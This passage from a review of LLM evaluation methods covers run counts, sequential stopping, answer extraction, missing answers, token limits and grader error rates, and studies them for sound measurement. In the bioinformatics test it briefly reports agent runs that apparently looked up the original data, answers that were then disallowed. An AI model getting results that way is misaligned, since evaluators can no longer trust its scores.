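After multiplying out, only two terms depend on $K$: $\omega^2c_rK$, which grows with it, and $\sigma^2c_q/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

Zhou and colleagues derived the same expression for the score of a single method. In their LeetCode data, prediction variance was 0.28 times the data variance, so repetition was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a model output. Their five runs would have been optimal if a problem cost 88 times as much as an output. Repetition helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. If data noise is a fifth of the paired variance, the ratio of prediction variance to data variance under the square root is 4 instead of 0.28.

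Suppose a new coding task costs $300 to write and check, and running both methods on it costs $3, roughly the price on SWE-bench Verified. With that ratio of 4, the best number of runs is 20. A budget of $72,000 pays for 200 tasks with 20 runs each, enough to detect a gap of 4.9 points, or 237 tasks with a single run each, enough to detect a gap of 9.1 points. The exact number of runs matters little near the optimum, since 10 runs instead of 20 would widen the confidence interval by only about 3%.

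Every method in the table is tested on the same questions. Comparing six methods instead of two therefore triples the cost of each round of runs but leaves the cost of writing a question unchanged, so the optimum in this example falls from 20 runs to between 11 and 12.

If suitable unused questions already exist, $c_q$ is close to zero and the best plan is one run on as many questions as possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this with a fixed number of model calls and a pool of 200 items. Running each item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned allocation that used new items first and then varied the prompt wording. Making one call per item with a single prompt stopped improving results once the items ran out.

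Most people who compare methods on a small benchmark are in that last position, since they have used every question and can't write more. They can add runs until they approach the floor, or use other benchmarks as well. Wang suggests combining the $z$ values from several benchmarks by dividing their sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Three benchmarks that each give a $z$ of 1.5 would give a combined $z$ of 2.6, for a p-value of about 0.01. The combined $z$ measures general superiority across the three, and it would be misleading if the benchmarks shared many questions.

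### Recommended run counts for agents

Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation they measured between runs to calculate how many runs a comparison on SWE-bench Verified needs. The standard deviation of their agents' scores across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a gap with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent if the gap is two points and 36 if it is one point. For the one-point gap, the agents whose scores varied least would need 8 runs, and those whose scores varied most would need 51.

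These numbers apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out data noise. For a claim about similar tasks, even unlimited runs on these 500 can't reliably detect a gap below 2.8 points if accuracy is 50% and data noise is a fifth of the paired variance. Nine runs are therefore enough to show that one agent is two points better on SWE-bench Verified, but may not be enough to show that it is better at fixing bugs in general.

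What counts as a run depends on the method. The agents that Zeng and colleagues studied first rewrite their own instructions or tools over several rounds, and the rewriting comes out differently each time. Testing one finished agent repeatedly says nothing about this variation. The whole process has to start again, so the number of runs depends on $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread in true quality between separately produced agents and $\sigma$ is the noise in testing one of them:

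$$N = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\delta^2}$$

After more than a thousand repetitions of such processes, Zeng and colleagues estimated that the median published lead of 3.4 points requires about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark, 10 on office questions, 19 on a simulated household and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench requires 181 runs per method. With only one run per method, a table would pick the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench just 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. These figures treat the test tasks as fixed.

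The number of repeated runs varies widely between papers. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, runs each agent three times per item and averages the marks before computing an interval over items, so the error bar still includes the noise from the choice of items. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) uses 30 runs per configuration, although its power analysis called for only nine, because its goal was to measure how much results vary between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the advice of Bjarnason and colleagues and uses 52 runs for each pairing of coding agent and model, all on a single task. Its results are precise for that task but don't show how the agents would compare on others.

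No single number of runs suits all these cases, so Zhou and colleagues' advice to start with a pilot of two or three runs is more useful than a fixed number. In their data, a pilot on half of the problems predicted the correlation between runs on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, close to the 0.08 error with all five runs. An evaluator can put the pilot's variances into Miller's formula to see whether more runs would help.

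### When a better average is the wrong target

Averaging many runs measures the expected accuracy of a single answer very precisely. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, but describes cases in which expected accuracy is misleading.

Suppose one method has a solve rate of 60% on every question of a true/false test, and another has 90%. The 30-point gap is real, but a user can nearly erase it by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. A vote over 101 outputs raises the first method to about 98%. Voting helps only on questions with a solve rate above one half, where the right answer is also the most common one.

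A reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker, can even reverse the order of two methods. In another of Wang's examples, one method has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while its rival always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The rival therefore leads on average accuracy, 50% to 10%. If the user can recognise a correct answer and retry, the first method overtakes the rival after seven attempts per question and reaches 99% after 44, while the rival stays at 50%. Wang notes that further training can produce this trade-off by raising average accuracy while making the outputs less varied.

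Averaging over repeated runs can also make a gap statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. In the earlier example, where the solve rates were 60% and 61%, running each model about 375 times on 100 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The usual remedy is to choose a margin beforehand and test whether the gap exceeds it, but this takes more questions. If the true gap is five points and the evaluator wants to show that it is more than two, the test has to detect a difference of three points rather than five. Near 50% accuracy, with one run of each method, the number of questions needed rises from 785 to 2,180.

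### Stopping early

An evaluator may want to stop testing as soon as one method is clearly ahead. Doing this with an ordinary significance test produces extra false positives, because every look at the data is another chance for a random difference to reach significance. With five equally spaced looks at a 5% threshold, two equal methods have about a 14% chance of appearing different at some point.

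*Group sequential testing*, a technique from clinical trials, corrects for this by raising the threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called the Pocock boundary, which applies the same stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, $z$ must exceed 2.41 instead of 1.96. The evaluator also has to plan for about 23% more questions in case the test runs to the end, so the 785 questions for a five-point gap become about 965, but the test often stops well before that. It can also stop for other reasons, such as when a useful gap has become unlikely or the two methods are clearly within a chosen margin of each other.

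Arviv and colleagues found, using results from a leaderboard of vision-language models, that comparing two models more than two points apart usually required at most 40% of the questions, while comparing two models less than 1.2 points apart typically required all of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, reaches the same conclusion about close models.

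These savings don't carry over to small benchmarks. The procedure first checked the results after 600 of the leaderboard's 14,400 questions, and most of the benchmarks in this comparison would have run out of questions by then. The survey by Ling and colleagues also covers methods that use a well-chosen subset of questions to predict the score on the full benchmark, but that prediction still includes the full benchmark's data noise.

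On a small benchmark, it makes more sense to use every question and stop adding runs once the comparison is settled. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, developed a test that lets evaluators check the results after every complete run, without fixing the number of runs in advance. The test can be understood as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that method A is better. If A is not better, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore stop and declare A better when the fortune reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Comparing many pairs requires a larger fortune. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the test settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after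 two runs. Gao and colleagues note that the verdicts apply only to those questions, so the method saves runs but does not reduce data noise, the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

Being free to stop at any time requires many more questions when new ones keep arriving. Kotawala found that it multiplied the required number on MMLU-Pro by 2.15. Two models there differed by 1.9 points with an ordinary p-value of about 0.00006, but the comparison still fell short of the standard for 80% power.

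*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops testing when the interval for a method's accuracy is narrow enough. A posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. The questions must come in random order, not sorted by subject, and the model must not change during the test. An evaluator who stops when one method looks better still risks false alarms. With a flat prior, a 97.5% probability that A is better corresponds closely to a two-sided p-value of 0.05, so checking that probability five times produces false alarms about as often as checking the p-value five times.

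## What happens to outputs with no readable answer?

When the marking program can't find an answer in an output, the output usually gets a 0, the same mark as a wrong answer. More runs don't solve this problem.

### How an output ends up without a mark for its content

The answer may be somewhere the extraction program doesn't search. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a question about average speed whose correct answer is option B. Qwen2.5-7B ended its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version with further training put the letter B in a box, a notation common in mathematics benchmarks. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the second output right and the first wrong.

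Other outputs stop too early. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, seventeen responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens while still reasoning and gave no final answer. A badly chosen stop signal can also cut outputs short. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which ended every output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

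Some models also refuse to answer. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested language models as graders, found that one model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another given the same prompts declined none. Some refusals are sensible. When *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical exam questions, some GPT-5 models returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing.

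Sometimes the model never receives a valid request. The script for SecEval, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, limited output to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extraction program then searched the error messages for answer letters. A few of the letters it found matched the answer key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

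An output may also contain several answers. In one task in the audit, the prompt requires a severity rating on the last line, but the official program takes the last rating anywhere in the output. The two rules gave different results on 30.4% of the outputs for which at least one of them yielded a rating. Accepting a hedge such as "B, or possibly C" gives the method two guesses.

### Count it as wrong, drop it, retry, or read it again

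The policy for missing answers can decide which method leads. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,200 hard science questions with different system prompts, including a single line ("You are a helpful assistant") and a long profile of a scientific profession. On the first attempt, provider errors ended 335 calls with the short prompt and only 14 with the profile. The counts allow three comparisons:

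| Policy for failed calls | Short prompt | Profile | Profile's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 54.0% | 71.6% | +17.6 |
| Drop | 74.9% | 72.4% | −2.5 |
| Retry | 71.4% | 72.2% | +0.8 |

The last row covers the 1,193 questions that eventually got a response with every prompt in the study. Counting failures as wrong shows what a user who never retries would get, but it doesn't show that the profile's expertise helped, because long prompts about unrelated professions were just as reliable.

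Dropping outputs with no readable answer means that each method is scored only on the questions where its answer could be read. A method with $R$ right answers and $M$ missing ones on $n$ questions scores $R/(n-M)$. On a task that asks for the root cause of a security flaw, Berriche and colleagues could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs. Both were correct, so its official score was 100%, but it would be 0.2% with all 1,000 questions in the denominator.

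Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose a method solves 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones, for a score of 60%. With a lower token limit, it runs out of tokens on half of the hard questions, including 15 that it used to solve. It now solves 105 questions instead of 120, but its score rises to 70% (105/150) if the 50 unfinished questions are dropped.

An evaluator can instead drop a question for every method if any method has no answer to it. Kassis dropped 43 of 4,531 questions this way because they still had no response after retries. Every method is then scored on the same questions, but the method that fails most often largely determines which questions remain. If it fails on hard ones, the other methods lose questions on which they could have shown an advantage.

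Retrying makes sense for errors unrelated to the answer, such as an overloaded server. Artificial Analysis makes up to 30 attempts, reviews the remaining failures by hand and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. Retrying refusals or unfinished answers is more questionable, because a method that gives a wrong answer doesn't get another attempt.

A second language model can often find an answer that a fixed pattern misses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first searches each response for patterns such as "the answer is", then asks GPT-4o-mini for the answer letter and uses the pattern result only if GPT-4o-mini fails. But the second model may supply an answer that the response doesn't contain. Lyu gave the language-model readers the question and the response but not the answer key. They agreed with Lyu's extraction program on 98.6%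 of the responses in which the program found an answer, and they found an answer that the program had missed in about a tenth of all responses.

### Token and time limits

The evaluator chooses the token limit, and a low one can hide nearly all of a model's ability. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K with several limits:

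| Limit, in tokens | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a second test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens brought no further gain. It made the average output only 1% longer, because most outputs ended well before the limit. Verma advises evaluators to use a separate set of questions to find a limit at which few outputs are cut off and accuracy has stopped rising.

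Agents can keep working for much longer, so a token limit high enough that they never reach it may be too expensive. On FrontierMath, a method that hits the million-token limit without an answer scores 0. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, counting input and output, Epoch AI forces it to submit an answer in its next message. An unfinished attempt can then earn a point, but the score doesn't show whether the answer was a forced guess or a finished solution.

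Kassis published the outcomes separately for a test in which agents analysed data to solve 60 bioinformatics problems. Each run ended after 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes. The totals over three runs with each prompt are:

| Outcome | Short prompt | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the token limit | 44 | 63 |
| Stopped at the time limit | 17 | 25 |
| Provider error | 1 | 0 |
| Finished without an answer | 0 | 0 |
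| Wrong answer | 15 | 7 |
| Right answer | 103 | 85 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

Kassis disallowed one right answer in each column because the agent appeared to have looked up the original data. That leaves solve rates of 56.7% with the short prompt and 46.7% with the profile. The profile led to fewer wrong answers, so they don't explain the ten-point gap. Without the runs that hit a limit, the profile leads by 91.3% to 85.7%.

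This reversal isn't good evidence that the profile improves reasoning, because the runs that finished may have been on easier problems. The software also sent the profile again at every turn, which used up the token budget faster. But a reader can see from the breakdown that a larger budget might change the result, which the two solve rates alone would not show.

*ArgGYM* (2026) counts unfinished answers as wrong because it treats finishing within the limit as part of solving the problem. It also repeats its comparison on only the cases where both models finished, to separate the effect of finishing more often from the effect of giving better answers. Whether unfinished answers are counted can greatly change measured accuracy. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of addition problems, depending on how they were written. Excluding those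 responses would have raised accuracy on problems of intermediate size by up to 0.58, on a scale normalised to 1.

### How much could the missing answers change?

Even without reading the missing outputs, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores they allow:

$$\frac{R}{n} \;\le\; \text{accuracy with nothing missing} \;\le\; \frac{R+M}{n}$$

Suppose 14 of method B's 200 outputs in the running example were unreadable and counted as wrong, while all of A's were readable. B's accuracy could then be anywhere from 57% (114/200) to 64% (128/200), depending on how many of the 14 should have counted as right. A's accuracy is 62%, so A could be anywhere from five percentage points ahead to two behind. If A also had unreadable outputs, its largest possible lead would come from counting all of A's unreadable outputs as right and all of B's as wrong, and its smallest from doing the reverse.

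Counting missing answers as wrong gives the lower bound for a score. Dropping them gives a value between the lower and upper bounds, here 114/186 or 61.3%, which is right only if the unreadable outputs are correct as often as the readable ones. The bounds don't need that assumption, but they aren't confidence intervals because they don't account for chance error.

Someone now reads the 14 outputs and finds the right answer in ten of them. Six of these are on questions that A solved, and four are on questions that both methods had seemed to fail:

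| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 105 | 19 | 124 |
| **A wrong** | 19 | 57 | 76 |
| **Total** | 124 | 76 | 200 |

Both methods now have 124 right answers, so the five-point lead is gone. Each correctly answers 19 questions that the other doesn't. The tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 6 points.

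Bounds are most useful when few answers are missing. Across Kassis's nine text benchmarks, 42 responses were still missing after retries with the short prompt, and none with the profile. The profile trailed by 0.6 points on average, with bounds of −1.1 and −0.1, so the missing responses could not have put it ahead. On one benchmark, however, 12 missing responses out of 600 were enough to make it unclear which of the two scored higher. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which asks models to choose between two actions, one Gemini configuration made no definite choice 44.51% of the time, which would put the bounds too far apart to be of much use.

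### Same outputs, different extraction

The cleanest way to measure how answer extraction affects scores is to store the outputs and score them again with a different extraction rule. Verma scored one set of GSM8K outputs with three rules. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the response and 87.87% when it took the number after a required marker. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

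A poor extraction rule affects a comparison most when it misses more answers from one method than from the other. Chandak and colleagues suspected that some reasoning training had mainly taught models the expected answer format, and Lyu measured this on stored outputs. Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models with versions of them trained mostly on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests in other subjects. The average gain from training was 22.5 points when answers were extracted with programs from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that also accepted answers stated in the text. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from answer format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses. The original models usually stated their answers in the text, while the trained models used the box more often.

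This may not hold for larger models. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the original model already used the box when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and ran some of the programs on benchmarks that their developers don't use them for, so the 82% isn't an estimate for published results. But the choice of program clearly matters, since the largest and smallest gains that different programs measured from the same outputs typically differed by 15 points.

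Extraction can also change the order of a whole table. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern matching with the verdicts of a language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B ignored the requested format in more than 60% of its outputs. Pattern matching lowered its score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because of unreadable answers, and moved it down about 13 places. In other cases, the program found the answer but did not recognise it as equivalent to the reference answer. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU by 80% to 79%, but human readers put Qwen ahead by 85% to 80%.

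Better extraction doesn't always change how methods rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction for Korean questions and rescored every response, and the rankings barely changed. Rankings tend to hold when all methods lose a similar share of their answers, so a table should give the share of readable outputs for each method. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, found that compression raised this share from 49% to 88% for one Gemma model, which could look like a gain in accuracy. The study doesn't report gains where fewer than 95% of the uncompressed outputs were readable.

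### Same questions, different format instructions

A format instruction can also change the answers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, such as JSON and LaTeX, on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and a set of logic puzzles. If a response didn't follow the format, they still tried to recover its answer, so that the comparison would measure reasoning. The instruction alone lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. Letting a model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

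Format instructions changed the order of close competitors. On average across the three tests, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B led GPT-5.4 nano by 72.7% to 70.8% with free-form answers, but trailed it by 71.8% to 73.3% with format instructions. Small benchmarks often can't detect such effects. Among the open-weight models, 41 of 48 comparisons were significant on the 500 questions of MATH-500, but only 7 of 48 were on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

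The evidence for a general effect of output format is mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. A faulty instruction can still ruin a comparison. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit had a placeholder in its answer template, which Gemma-4 copied instead of answering. Two other models returned mostly empty outputs, and a fourth continued the instructions. All four gave valid responses once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

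### Is following the format part of the ability?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. This makes sense when another program has to use the output. For example, a payment system can't process a payment if it can't find the amount. *JMed48k* also counts refusals as wrong, because a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, not whether a candidate knows when to abstain. In *ManagerBench*, one of the two actions is always safe, so a model that declines to choose has failed to resolve the dilemma.

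Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't distort scores for knowledge or mathematics. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was designed to measure the ability to follow a format. A person can easily find the answer in "B) 5 m/s", and a developer can often extract it with a better program or a second model call.

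A model isn't at fault for leaving out a box that the prompt didn't request. But in Lyu's experiments, format still accounted for 79% of the gain when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed letter. Training had therefore taught those models something useful, but mostly to follow that instruction rather than to answer more science questions correctly. Evaluators could show this difference by reporting both accuracy under an extraction rule that accepts any clearly stated answer and the share of outputs that followed the requested format. If they keep the raw outputs, they can calculate both without running the models again.

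## How do graders misjudge answers, and can that reorder methods?

After extraction, the grader decides whether the answer matches the answer key. "$5" and "5 dollars" are the same amount, but a program that compares them character by character treats them as different. If amounts in the key are formatted like "$5" and method B always writes "5 dollars", B loses a point on every question about money, even though its answers and the key are both correct.

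### How graders compare an answer with the key

*Exact matching* checks whether an answer and the key are identical strings, often after ignoring spaces and capitalization. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers in any form that the key's author did not foresee. In an example from *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked which airline a jet in a photograph belonged to. It answered "Air France" and got no point because the key was "Airfrance".

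A *symbolic check* converts both answers into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal, so it can match 3/6 with 1/2. It fails when the conversion fails or when its rules for equality are too narrow. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors made by the checker that the company's public leaderboard had used. The checker could not parse "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and likewise "k = 1" and "1".

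Graders need a tolerance to accept rounded answers, but the tolerance can also make them accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. This does no harm on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but off-by-one errors are common in counting problems with large answers.

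A *model judge*, a language model like the one that grades HLE-Diamond, can handle forms that nobody wrote a rule for. In one problem from Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, the reference answer was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1)$$

and GPT-5 answered $\lceil n(n+1)/3\rceil$, which is n(n+1)/3 rounded up. The two are equal for every $n$, but it takes some work to see this. GPT-5 mini accepted the answer. Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model trained for grading, rejected it because the reference contained no rounding.

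Model judges can also be far too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites an experiment in which the responses contained only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". On average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. With such a judge, a method that ran out of tokens just after starting to respond could still get a point.

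Many evaluators combine these techniques in a *cascade*, where fast rules grade every answer and a model judge regrades only the ones the rules rejected. The judge can correct the rules when they reject a right answer, but not when they accept a wrong one.

### How grading errors change a gap

Suppose a method's true accuracy is $p$. The grader accepts a share $s$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. The table then shows

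$$\text{observed accuracy} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If two methods have the same $s$ and $f$, subtracting one observed accuracy from the other gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (s-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

The gap shrinks by the factor $s-f$, but the better method stays ahead as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two graders on MATH-500. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to two methods with true accuracies of 60% and 50%. The last row combines the two graders in a cascade, assuming that the judge also rejects 16.2% of the right answers that the rule checker rejected.

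| Grader | $s$ | $f$ | Method at 60% | Method at 50% | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| Rule checker | 0.896 | 0 | 53.8% | 44.8% | 9.0 |
| Model judge | 0.838 | 0.336 | 63.7% | 58.7% | 5.0 |
| Cascade | 0.983 | 0.336 | 72.4% | 66.0% | 6.5 |

The model judge's score for the better method is the closest to the truth, because the wrong answers it accepts partly offset the right answers it rejects. However, it halves the measured difference between the two methods. The rule checker underestimates both methods but preserves nearly all of the difference, so it is better for comparing them. The cascade accepts almost every right answer but, like the judge, also tends to accept wrong ones.

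A grader can create a gap between equally good methods if its error rates differ between them. Suppose two methods each answer 60% of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts no wrong answers. If it accepts 98% of one method's right answers and 90% of the other's, their scores are 58.8% and 54.0%. This could happen just because the methods write fractions or units differently.

When both the accuracies and the error rates differ, the observed gap is exactly

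$$(\bar s-\bar f)(p_A-p_B)+\bar p\,(s_A-s_B)+(1-\bar p)(f_A-f_B)$$

where a bar means the average of the two methods' values. Differences in $s$ matter most between strong methods, which have many right answers to lose, and differences in $f$ matter most between weak ones. Suppose method A is truly at 62% and method B at 57%, and the grader accepts 90% of A's right answers and 99% of B's. A then scores 55.8% and B 56.4%, so the worse method leads.

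### Measured error rates

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers. Model judges usually err by accepting wrong answers, but one, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the type of grader which way it will err.

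Xin measured false rejections without human labelling by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the library's default setting, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop at the end.

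These percentages show how $s$ could differ between methods, though, as Xin acknowledges, they aren't values of $s$ for any real method, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. For example, if one method usually ends its answers with a full stop and another doesn't, a checker that mishandles full stops will penalise only the first.

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to olympiad physics problems with rules, then used a model judge to grade the answers the rules had rejected. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, and the judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981. The rules had therefore accepted only 29.65% of all the answers eventually accepted, and adding the judge raised Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy from 11% to 37%.

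That 29.65% is a true value of $s$ only if the cascade was right, and Chen and colleagues did not compare its judgments with human ones. A judge as lenient as the one on MATH-500 would have accepted about 2,000 of the 5,981 answers even if all were wrong. More reassuringly, the extra acceptances were concentrated among equations, intervals, numbers and short phrases, which have many equivalent forms, and the two stages agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

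Some audits report wrongful rejections as a share of all rejections, which is not the same as $1-s$. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two model judges and human reviewers to examine 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them. At that rate, an agent with a score of 40% would have completed another 6.4% of all tasks, so $s$ would be about 86% if the grader never accepted a failure. The audit covered no recorded successes, so it can't show whether that condition holds.

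The rate also depended on how a benchmark checks its tasks. On WebArena, which partly relies on matching text answers, five of 23 recorded failures were really successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. On WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, the audit found no such errors among 24 failures. Both samples are small, but they suggest that grading is easier when a task leaves a definite record.

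### Cases where regrading changed the order

Ballon and colleagues had five models answer 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of an earlier benchmark. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini then graded the same answers:

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Change on the hardest problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −3.9 |
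| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +6.7 |

Kimi led Gemini by 3.6 points with one judge and trailed it by 3.1 with the other. By Wang's rule, each lead is more than six standard errors, so either order would have passed a significance test. The last column shows how much a model's score rose when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge on the hardest of four groups of problems. In that group, changing the judge moved the gap between Gemini and Kimi by about 16 points, which is worrying for small benchmarks made up entirely of hard questions.

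To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded cases with a faulty question or answer key, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it had misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Nobody checked the other 92% of GPT-5's answers, on which the judges agreed.

Most of these errors cancelled out in GPT-5's total. GPT-5's two scores differ by only about 44 problems, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If we take GPT-5 mini's verdicts as correct, Omni-Judge had an $s$ of about 95% and an $f$ of about 23% on GPT-5's answers.

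The audit makes GPT-5 mini's ranking more credible but doesn't directly confirm that Gemini belongs in first place. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's score barely changed. Gemini's rise depends on answers they did not examine.

Hugging Face used Math-Verify to regrade 3,751 models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The regrade raised scores by an average of 4.66 points and reshuffled the top 20. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, largely because the old program could not extract boxed answers. The regrade fixed both answer extraction and answer comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the reshuffling came from comparison alone.

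Replacing one grader with another doesn't guarantee that every row of a table is graded the same way. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, found that the published grader for ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark, accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones, and used Math-Verify for that benchmark instead. It also copied some scores from a public leaderboard or from developers' own reports, so $s$ and $f$ may differ between rows even if the methods' answers look alike.

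### Tests that accept wrong code

Coding benchmarks grade answers with tests, which tend to pass some incorrect answers. One SWE-bench Verified task required a program to convert a database password to text before using it. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 edits without the conversion passed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests cover code that the old ones missed and target plausible but wrong fixes. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 edits that passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. The runner-up's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and it took the lead.

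If the new tests are right, the old ones accepted 44% of the top agent's wrong edits and 35% of the runner-up's. In the formula for the observed gap, the top agent's lower true accuracy contributes −1.9 points and its higher $f$ contributes +3.3, which add up to its 1.4-point lead on the original leaderboard.

The new tests may reject some valid fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected even the reference fix. Yu and colleagues required the reference fix to pass and loosened tests that were tied too closely to it. This reduces the risk, but the tests could still reject valid fixes that work differently from the reference.

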